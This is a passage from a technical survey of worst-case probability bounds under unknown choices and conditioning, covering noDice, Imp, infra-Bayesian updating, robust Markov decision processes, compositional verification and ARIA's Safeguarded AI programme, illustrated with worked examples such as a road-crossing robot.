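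Runs with a failed observation do not count. We want the highest probability of "true" among the remaining runs. Looking only at the tails branch, option A is clearly better, since it gives ½ and B gives 1/20. For the whole program the order is reversed:

| Option | "True" and no failed observation | No failed observation | Conditional probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 + ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
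| B | 0.375 + ½ × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.37625 | 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525 | 301/420 ≈ 0.717 |

Under option B, the observation fails in most runs where the coin lands tails. Conditioning discards these runs, which gives more weight to the heads branch, where "true" is more likely.

Let v be the highest conditional probability of "true" that the whole program can achieve. The best choice in the tails branch maximizes the probability that the observation succeeds and the result is "true", minus v times the probability that the observation succeeds. This difference is 0.25 − 0.5v for A and 0.0025 − 0.05v for B, so B is better when v exceeds 0.55. The right choice on tails therefore depends on the heads branch, because that branch affects v. If we lower the 0.75 on heads to 0.55, v falls to 0.533 and A becomes better.

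*noDice* cites a 2018 proof by Federico Olmedo and colleagues that no expectation transformer defined command by command can handle both conditioning and unknown choice.

### How noDice computes conditional bounds

noDice computes the highest conditional probability of a result for programs without loops. A program with only two variables is enough to illustrate the method. It sets x by an unknown choice, makes y true with probability ⅔, observes that x or y is true, and returns y.

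1. *Boolean formulas.* One formula describes the output, here y, and another describes when all observations succeed, here "x or y". A list records the order of the choices and the probability of each random one.
2. *Decision diagram.* noDice combines the formulas into a graph that tests one variable at a time and ends in "true", "false" or "rejected". The graph merges identical parts and skips tests that make no difference.
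3. *Markov decision process.* Each test of a random variable becomes a random step, and each test of an unknown choice becomes a choice between two actions.
4. *Conditional reachability.* noDice finds the highest probability of ending in "true", given that the run does not end in "rejected".

If x is true, no run fails the observation and the answer is ⅔. If x is false, every run with y false fails the observation and is rejected, so the answer is 1. The maximum is therefore 1, and a scheduler that controls x can make y look certain by making x false.

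The last step uses a binary search from Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models. For each guess v, we score a run 1 − v if it ends in "true", −v if it ends in "false" and 0 if it ends in "rejected". The highest expected score is positive exactly when the highest conditional probability exceeds v, so each guess needs only an ordinary backward calculation. The search continues until the answer is accurate to 10⁻⁶.

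The diagram has to test the variables in program order, because an unknown choice may depend on earlier coins but not on later ones. Liell-Cock and Staton's language can use any order, since it fixes the named choices before it computes any probabilities. Its exact method needs a separate pass for each of the 2ᵏ assignments to k names.

In the main example in *noDice*, a plane is about to land while a vehicle crosses the runway. The vehicle starts to the left of the runway. In each of three time steps, it moves one place to the right with probability 0.5 or 0.75, depending on an unknown choice. A sensor reports the true position with probability 0.9 and otherwise one of the three positions at random. Its readings are "left", "runway", "right". Given these readings, noDice computes a probability of at most 3.6% that the vehicle is still on the runway.

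We can check this by hand. In the worst case, the vehicle moves at the slower rate until the last step, when it switches to the faster one if it is still on the left. Without the readings, the maximum would be about 44%. Replacing each unknown choice with a fair coin would give a conditional probability of only 2.2%, more than a third below the worst case.

The benchmarks compare noDice with Storm, which received the same problems directly as Markov decision processes. These are the largest cases with unknown choices from five groups:

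| Problem | noDice | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Runway with 45 positions | 1.5 s | 8.7 s |
| Collecting 10 distinct coupons | 7.4 s | 25.9 s |
| Logical formula with 40 variables | 19.7 s | more than 20 min |
| Forwarding packets through a network | 67 s | 0.08 s |
| Protocol for exchanging signed contracts | 234 s | 0.3 s |

On the runway problem, noDice reduces about a million states to 2,200. It generally does well when a state involves many variables, because the diagram merges states that behave alike. Storm is much faster when a few variables describe the state, since building the diagram then takes more time than it saves. The number of unknown choices hardly affects the running time. In the logic problem, it stays between 19.5 and 19.7 seconds whether none or all of the 40 variables are unknown choices.

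### Observations with unused results

Sarkis and Zanasi add an observation command to the language they interpret in BImP, and test it on an old riddle. A family has two children, each independently a girl with probability ½. Given that at least one is a girl, what is the probability that both are? The observation leaves three of the four equally likely combinations, and one of them has two girls, so the answer is ⅓.

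In the second version, one child is a toddler and the other a teenager. An unknown choice decides which one you meet, and the child you meet is a girl. If she is the toddler, two possible families remain and the answer is ½. If she is the teenager, the answer is also ½, so the unknown choice doesn't affect the result. The answer differs from ⅓ because the evidence now concerns a particular child.

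This depends on the choice being independent of the children's sexes. If the choice came after the coin tosses, convex sets and noDice would allow a parent who knows both children to decide whom you meet. If the parent introduces a girl whenever possible, the answer is again ⅓. If the parent introduces a boy whenever possible, you meet a girl only when both children are girls, so the answer is 1. The bounds are then ⅓ and 1. In Liell-Cock and Staton's version of the riddle, the sex of one child is entirely unknown, so the probability of two boys given at least one boy lies between 0 and ½.

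Observation also breaks the deletion rule, which removes any step whose result is not used later. "Observe that at least one child is a girl" returns nothing that a later step uses, but deleting it changes the answer from ⅓ to ¼. Even an observation that is independent of the output can affect the answer if it occurs in only one branch. In the program with options A and B, deleting both observations would make A the better option, with probability 0.625.

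Sarkis and Zanasi note that observations can still be reordered and regrouped without changing the result. Each observation removes the runs that fail it, so the same runs remain whichever observation comes first. This works because their programs rescale the reduced weights only at the end.

### Rescaling too early

Rescaling after every step would keep every intermediate result an ordinary distribution, but the answer would then depend on how the steps are grouped. *Normalized Probabilistic Semantics is Not Associative* (2025) shows this with a version of the Monty Hall problem that has no unknown choices. The player picks the middle door, the host tosses a fair coin if he can open either of the other doors, and we observe that he opens the left one.

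- If we rescale once at the end, the car is in the middle with weight ⅓ × ½ = 1/6 and on the right with weight ⅓. Switching wins with probability ⅔.
- If we first combine the host's step with the observation and rescale, the host opens the left door for certain whenever that is possible. The middle and the right then both have weight ⅓, and switching wins with probability ½.

The paper interprets the second grouping as an intervention. Someone forces the host to open the left door, and the show stops if this is impossible. The open door then carries no information about whether the car is in the middle or on the right.

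The difference between rescaling before averaging and rescaling after it can be too small to notice. Suppose a third of patients have an illness, and a test is positive for 75% of the ill and 50% of the healthy. The result is blurred, and we judge it positive with probability 75%. Rescaling at the end, known as Pearl's update, gives a probability of illness of 5/13, or about 38.5%. Rescaling for each possible result and then averaging, known as Jeffrey's update, gives 13/35, or about 37.1%.

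No other rescaling rule avoids the problem. The paper proves that the only available distributive law is the black-hole law, which would make any observation that may fail certain to fail. The paper therefore gives up associativity and uses the two groupings to express observations and interventions in one language.

### Keeping the value of the branches that did not happen

The person with the ticket would have done better to follow the original plan and take it after either report. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, updates beliefs in a way that preserves such plans. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for finitely many outcomes.

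A belief is a set of pairs (m, b), where m is a probability distribution over complete histories multiplied by a scale factor, and b is a non-negative number called the *offset*. The value of a score f under a pair is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the expected value of f times the scale factor. The agent evaluates each policy by its lowest value over all pairs and chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest.

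Let g be the score that the agent's plan earns on each history. After observing B, each pair becomes

(m restricted to B, b + m(g outside B)).

The offset includes what the plan would have scored on histories outside B, which the generalised Bayes rule would drop. A new policy with score f on B then has the value m(f on B) + m(g outside B) + b, where g is the plan's score. This is exactly the value that the original belief assigned to following the new policy on B and the plan elsewhere. The agent therefore ranks its options on B as it would have at the start.

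For the coins, the plan is to take the ticket after either report. The coins match, and the two extreme values of q give:

| | Offset from the mismatch branch | Take the ticket | Take the 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | ½ | 0 + ½ = 0.5 | 0.2 + ½ = 0.7 |
| q = 1 | 0 | ½ + 0 = 0.5 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| Lowest value | | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The agent takes the ticket, as planned. If q is 0, the ticket is worthless now but would have paid after a mismatch. A final step rescales all the values in the same way, which preserves their order. When the set contains a single pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

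The offset depends on the plan. If the agent had planned to take the 0.4 after a mismatch, the offset would be 0.2 for every q, and the 0.4 would also be the better option after a match. The rule keeps an agent consistent with its plan but does not ensure that the plan is good.

This consistency holds for agents that maximize the lowest expected value of one fixed, bounded score on complete histories, including histories that the evidence has already ruled out. It does not provide bounds on conditional probabilities. After rescaling, the ticket in the example has value 1, even though the model allows a probability of 1 that X landed tails. An operator who must keep the risk of a collision below 1% given the present readings needs the generalised Bayes rule, because an offset would let a low risk under other readings compensate for a high risk under these.

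### A first experiment with learning agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first learning agent of this kind, for problems in which the agent's actions do not change the state of the world. They first gave it a single pair and a choice between two slot machines, and it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

Next, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism reset the chances of a reward before every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. By doing so, it can miss out on at most 0.3 per round, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chooses the first. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme case. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second machine.

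A third test used Newcomb's problem. An open box holds $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only the closed box. The agent knew the predictor's accuracy and had nothing to learn. It took only the closed box when the accuracy exceeded 55%, which is the best policy.

Learning mattered in the last test because the agents did not know which of two machines gave rewards more often. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other did so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 machine also had a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as an unknown choice and used ordinary probabilities for the rest. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the actual world.

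| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Its drawback was its performance in safe worlds, where each choice of the worse machine adds 0.4 to regret. Its median regret there was 39.6, which means that it typically chose the worse machine 99 times.

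These results support worst-case planning more than they support the offset. The tests compared the agent only with ordinary Bayesians, not with an agent that keeps a set of distributions and updates it by the generalised Bayes rule, so they cannot separate the effect of the offset from that of worst-case planning. The coin example suggests that the offset would make a difference in tasks where one unknown quantity affects several branches and the agent must act after learning which branch it is in. Aryal and colleagues list decisions over several steps as future work.

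## Sound worst-case bounds for a model built from parts

An engineer often has a range for the failure rate of each part and needs a bound for the whole system. The bound is sound if it holds for every behaviour possible in the modelled world. Soundness depends on the rule used to combine the parts, because every such rule assumes something about what can influence the unknown choices.

### A robot crossing a road

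Liell-Cock and Staton imagine their two-move robot crossing a road. Each successful move takes it half the way across, and a failed move leaves it where it was. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot must not end in the middle of the road, which happens when exactly one move succeeds. Suppose the designers accept a risk of at most 0.5.

Assume first that both success probabilities, p and q, are fixed before the robot starts. The risk is then

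p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

For a fixed q this is a straight line in p, and for a fixed p it is a straight line in q, so the extreme values occur at the ends of the ranges:

| p | q | First move succeeds, second fails | First move fails, second succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

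The risk lies between 0.18 and 0.48, so the robot passes.

Now let the second probability depend on how the first move went. If it is s after a success and t after a failure, the risk is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)t.

The worst values are s = 0.6 and t = 0.9, which give 0.4p + 0.9(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.24 + 0.36 = 0.60. The best values are s = 0.9, t = 0.6 and p = 0.9, which give 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. The robot now fails, although the ranges for the single moves have not changed.

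The risk can reach 0.60 without a hostile opponent, for example if a motor controller starts gently, then pushes harder after a failed move but stays gentle after a successful one. Worn wheels cannot have this effect if their condition stays the same throughout. Random weather cannot either if it fixes both probabilities before the start, because the risk is then an average of values between 0.18 and 0.48. The bound of 0.48 is sound only if the first result does not affect the second probability.

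Composing convex sets gives 0.60, while naming the unknown choices, with one name per move, gives 0.48. Liell-Cock and Staton proved that names never enlarge the set, which explains the direction of the difference, but we have to know about the robot to tell which number applies.

Suppose instead that the success probability depends only on the robot's position, with a fixed value a at the roadside and b in the middle. A robot that fails its first move tries again from the roadside, so the risk is a(1 − b) + (1 − a)a. For b = 0.6 this equals 1.4a − a², which has its maximum of 0.49 at a = 0.7. Checking only the ends of the range would underestimate this maximum as 0.48.

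Finally, the engineer may know only how often each move succeeds overall. If each succeeds in 60% of runs, both might succeed in 20% and exactly one in the other 80%. The second move would then succeed in only a third of the runs where the first did, which is below the range of 0.6 to 0.9. So even the bound of 0.60 is sound only if the range still holds once the first result is known.

| What the engineer assumes | Risk of ending in the middle |
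|---|---|
| Both probabilities are fixed before the start | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Each position has one fixed probability | 0.18 to 0.49 |
| The second probability may depend on the first result | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| Only the overall success rates are in the range | 0 to 0.80 |

### Robust and interval decision processes

Planners face the same question in a *robust Markov decision process*, where they know only a set that contains the true transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the problem as a game in which the planner picks a policy and an opponent, usually called nature, picks the transition probabilities that make the policy perform worst.

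The set of transition probabilities is *s-rectangular* if any distributions it allows for one state can occur together with any it allows for another. It is *(s,a)-rectangular* if this also holds for different actions in the same state. Rectangularity permits *dynamic programming*, the backward calculation that also works for imprecise Markov chains. For the robot, a state consists of its position and the number of moves left:

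| State | Highest risk |
|---|---|
| Middle, one move left | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Roadside, one move left | 0.9 |
| Roadside, two moves left | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60 |

If the two states with one move left have to share a success probability, the set is not rectangular. The true maximum is then 0.48, but the backward calculation still gives 0.60.

Grand-Clément proves that dynamic programming gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors exactly when the convex hull of the set is s-rectangular. This is partly because the calculation at each state uses only the distributions available there, so it ignores any link between states. In effect, it solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, so the result is a sound bound but may be loose.

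In an *interval* decision process, each transition has a lower and an upper probability. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) classifies these models as (s,a)-rectangular and notes that nature's problem at each state can be solved efficiently. One method starts each outcome at its lower probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. Suppose the next step leads to a crash with probability 0.01 to 0.05, a stall with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and normal operation with probability 0.7 to 0.9. The risk of damage is 1 after a crash, 0.2 after a stall and 0 otherwise.

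1. The lower probabilities add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19.
2. The crash takes 0.04 of this and reaches its limit of 0.05.
3. The stall takes the other 0.15 and reaches 0.25.
4. The highest risk is 0.05 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The survey's definition requires every possible transition to have a lower probability above zero, so that all members of the set allow the same transitions. This excludes a purely unknown choice, where the probability of an option may be 0.

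Engineers often estimate such ranges from data. If a set contains the true, fixed transition probabilities with 95% confidence, then with at least 95% confidence the robust policy performs at least as well as its computed worst-case value. The confidence must apply to the whole set, because two separate 95% ranges are guaranteed to both be right with only 90% confidence.

### The cost of linked parameters

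Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof that uses the standard NP-hard problem of finding a round trip that visits each of n towns exactly once.

1. The towns are the states, and the planner has nothing to decide. Nature assigns probabilities to the roads out of each town. The probabilities of the roads into each town must also add up to 1, and this condition links the states.
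2. The process starts in one town and earns a reward of 1 on every visit to it, so nature tries to delay each return.
3. The condition on incoming roads keeps the average time between visits to at most n steps. With a discount factor γ, varying return times earn more on average than constant ones with the same mean. The total reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this value only if every return takes exactly n steps.
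4. Nature can achieve this exactly when the road map contains a round trip through every town. Anyone who can compute the worst case can therefore tell whether such a trip exists.

Rectangular problems are easier, but not all of them are known to be solvable in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) studies sets defined by linear inequalities. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, an algorithm can evaluate a policy that depends only on the current state in polynomial time. Deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP, and for a fixed discount factor a standard method finds the best policy in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, the known upper bound for the decision problem is PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A polynomial-time algorithm for the decision problem would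 also solve *parity games*, and whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

### What an unknown choice can observe

Grand-Clément distinguishes three versions of nature that may change the probabilities at every step. It can choose them

- after observing the current state and the planner's action;
- after observing the state but before the planner acts;
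- before observing the state.

The first two versions lead to (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular problems, even if the original set contains links. The third preserves the links. The robot has no actions to choose from, so the first two versions give the same maximum risk, 0.60. If the success probability at each step is the same in every position, the third version gives 0.48.

An example adapted from Grand-Clément shows why observing the action matters. A player repeatedly picks one of two levers, and nature decides which one wins. Each round takes two time steps, a win gives a reward of 1 after the first step, and the discount factor is 0.9 per step. Winning every round would give a total discounted reward of 4.74.

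- If nature can switch the levers after observing the player's pick, it can make the player lose every round, so the guaranteed value is 0.
- If nature has to set the levers before each pick, the player can toss a coin every round and guarantee half the maximum, 2.37.
- If the levers never change, the player can toss a coin once, see which lever wins and use that one from then on. This guarantees 4.29.

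The strategy that learns assumes that the levers stay the same between rounds. If they can change before each round, it guarantees only 0.45, the expected value of the first round. Adding weighted averages to the set also lowers the guaranteed value back to 2.37, because the set then includes a lever that wins half the time at random, which gives the player nothing to learn.

In a distributed system, each component usually observes only its own part of what happens. A scheduler that observes everything can use one component's secret coin toss to guide another, as when the intruder's chance of success rose from ½ to 1. A *distributed scheduler* avoids this by giving each component its own rule, based only on what that component has observed.

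This restriction makes the model more realistic, but its exact bounds cannot be computed in general. Sergio Giro and Pedro D'Argenio proved in 2007 that no algorithm can calculate the highest probability of reaching a target over all distributed schedulers, or even approximate it reliably. The difficulty arises even when a scheduler observes nothing and must commit to a sequence of actions in advance. Azaria Paz showed in 1971 that no algorithm can always decide whether some sequence, of any length, reaches a target with probability above ½.

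For a fixed number of steps, an algorithm can try every deterministic set of local rules, although the number of sets grows very quickly. Without a step limit, an engineer can still compute the bound for a fully informed scheduler. This bound is sound because a fully informed scheduler can reproduce the behavior of any distributed one.

### Imp: unknown choices in a program's type

In *Imp*, the Haskell language of Liell-Cock and Staton, the robot program's type contains the names "move1" and "move2". If two steps in sequence use the same name, the compiler rejects the program with a duplicate-name error. A programmer who uses a component twice has to tag each use, which turns a name such as "f" into "move1.f" and "move2.f".

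The types prevent accidental sharing, but they cannot check whether the names match the situation being modelled. A programmer can use one name for the second move, or one name after a success and another after a failure. Both programs compile, but the first has a maximum risk of 0.48 and the second 0.60. In noDice, an unnamed choice may depend on earlier results, so the ordinary program gives 0.60 without names.

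Like noDice, Imp uses decision diagrams, one for each possible result. In the coin example with one shared choice, the diagram for "red" only tests a₁, because the coin makes no difference. With separate choices, it tests the coin and then either a₁ or a₂. To calculate a probability, Imp gives the end point "true" the value 1 and "false" the value 0, and works backwards, taking a weighted average at each test. A fair coin has weights of ½. An unknown choice has no weights until the user selects one of three methods:

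| Method | What it returns | Cost | Result for the robot's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | the true bounds | one pass for each of the 2ᵏ settings of k choices | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Gradient search | values that some setting attains, but perhaps not the extremes | a limited number of passes | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Interval arithmetic | limits that enclose the true range | one pass | 0 to 1.5 |

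Interval arithmetic gives each side of an unknown choice a weight between 0 and 1 but does not require the two weights to add up to 1. For the robot, the method's upper limit is the sum of the four risks in the first table, 0.48 + 0.42 + 0.42 + 0.18 = 1.5. This limit is sound but useless, since no probability exceeds 1. Liell-Cock and Staton recommend the method for quick screening before a more computationally demanding calculation.

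Gradient search starts with every unknown choice at ½ and repeatedly adjusts all of them in the direction that improves the score. It can stop too early. Suppose a program reports whether two unknown bits agree. If the bits are true with probabilities u and v, they agree with probability uv + (1 − u)(1 − v). At u = v = ½, changing either one alone has no effect, so the search stops there with a result of ½, although the true bounds are 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to restart from random points, but this doesn't guarantee finding the true bounds.

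The paper's demonstration also shows why a safety case should not rely on this method alone. In an extended version of the robot example, each move goes forward with probability 0.5 to 0.8, and otherwise goes backwards with probability 0 to 0.2. Reaching the far side scores 10 and ending in the middle scores −10. Liell-Cock and Staton report a worst expected score of 4.5, but their definitions allow a much lower one. If the robot goes forward with probability 0.5 each time and never goes backwards, it reaches the far side with probability ¼ and ends in the middle with probability ½. The expected score is then 2.5 − 5 = −2.5.

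Exact enumeration avoids such errors but becomes slow as the number of choices grows. Computing exact bounds is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Liell-Cock and Staton timed the three methods on versions of Ellsberg's urn with up to 15 colours. With 15 colours, exact enumeration has to try 2¹³ = 8,192 settings. They report the times only in a graph, on a scale from 0.001 to 100 milliseconds. The time for exact enumeration grows exponentially with the number of colours, while the times for the other two methods grow polynomially. Gradient search was accurate only up to nine colours.

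### Joining verified components

When a large model contains the same component many times, analysing that component only once saves work. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) treats Markov decision processes as boxes with entrances and exits, connected in a diagram. Its algorithm computes the best expected reward of the whole diagram from results about the individual boxes, which made the computation faster in the paper's experiments.

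Each box has to pass on every exit probability that could be the worst for some continuation, not just a single number. For example, the robot's first move is a box with two exits, "moved" with probability p and "stuck" with probability 1 − p. When a second move follows, the highest risk is 0.4 after "moved" and 0.9 after "stuck", so the worst value of p is 0.6. If the robot stopped after one move, it would be in the middle exactly when it had moved, so the worst value would be 0.9.

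With more exits, the possible exit probabilities form a convex set that may have very many corners. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (2024) uses *Pareto curves*, which keep only the trade-offs between exits that no other option beats.

Components that run in parallel can influence each other, so they need a different method. In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, an engineer proves a guarantee for one component and then uses it as an assumption when verifying another. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker and Hongyang Qu developed a version for probabilistic automata. Suppose a controller should warn a machine before cutting its power, and without a warning, the machine is damaged with probability at most 0.1.

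1. Prove that, under every scheduler, the controller gives the warning in at least 80% of runs.
2. Prove that the machine suffers damage in at most 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of runs under every scheduler that delivers the warning in at least 80% of runs.
3. Conclude that damage occurs in at most 2% of runs when the two components run together.

The conclusion does not require the components to be independent. For the machine, the controller's coin tosses are part of a scheduler that may choose at random, and the second proof covers all such schedulers. But multiplying the failure rates of two components would be unsound without a proof of independence. If two backups each fail in at most 1% of runs, they may fail together in as many as 1% of runs, rather than the 0.01% that multiplying would give. The chance that at least one fails is at most 2%, however they are related.

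The demonic outcome logic applies similar reasoning to programs. Its statements have the form "if the distribution over states satisfies φ beforehand, every possible distribution afterwards satisfies ψ". The ψ of one step can serve as the φ of the next, so proofs follow the structure of the program. For the robot, one would prove that the risk is at most 0.4 from the middle and 0.9 from the roadside, then combine these bounds to get 0.60. Unknown choices need care because the scheduler may randomize. If one option makes a crash certain and the other makes it impossible, "the probability of a crash is 0 or 1" holds for each option but not for a random choice between them.

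Engineers also want to replace a detailed component with a simpler one that allows more behaviour. Composing convex sets makes this safe, because if the new component's set contains the old component's set for every input, the new composite's set contains the old composite's set.

When components have named choices, an engineer has to compare them separately for each setting of those choices. Comparing only their convex sets is not enough. The earlier programs P and Q have the same convex sets for every input but different ones after a coin toss, so an engineer who replaced P with Q would get a bound that is too narrow.

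### What the safe-AI programmes require

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* called for world models with both kinds of uncertainty. Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), awarded research contracts in response. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described a £59 million effort to derive quantitative safety guarantees from scientific world models and mathematical proofs. The programme would also develop "gatekeeper" AI to identify and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

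Two requirements for world models in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* bear on composition. The modelling language must represent different sources of uncertainty, and models must "soundly over approximate" the domains they describe. A sound over-approximation includes everything the real system can do, and possibly more. The set behind the robot's bound of 0.60 over-approximates the set behind the bound of 0.48, but not the reverse.

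ARIA also wants software that checks proof certificates. A rectangular model makes this easy. For the robot, the certificate consists of the numbers 0.4, 0.9 and 0.60 for the three states in the backward calculation. The checker only has to confirm that, at each state, no allowed distribution gives a higher expected risk than the listed number. Bounds that rely on links between states generally can't be checked one state at a time.

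The programme has since changed. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped the second phase of the machine-learning part, which was to fund a dedicated team, because it expected frontier AI models to provide many of the required capabilities soon anyway. In the revised programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, current director Nora Ammann restates the original aim of using frontier AI in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees.

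ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also describes a newer call for "blue teams" to build and verify security-critical components and a "red team" to attack them. The programme also supported the work on Imp, which gives each unknown choice one fixed name, but this is often the wrong model in security. An attacker who can observe a component's behaviour can react to it, so a sound model has to let the attacker's choices depend on everything the attacker can observe.
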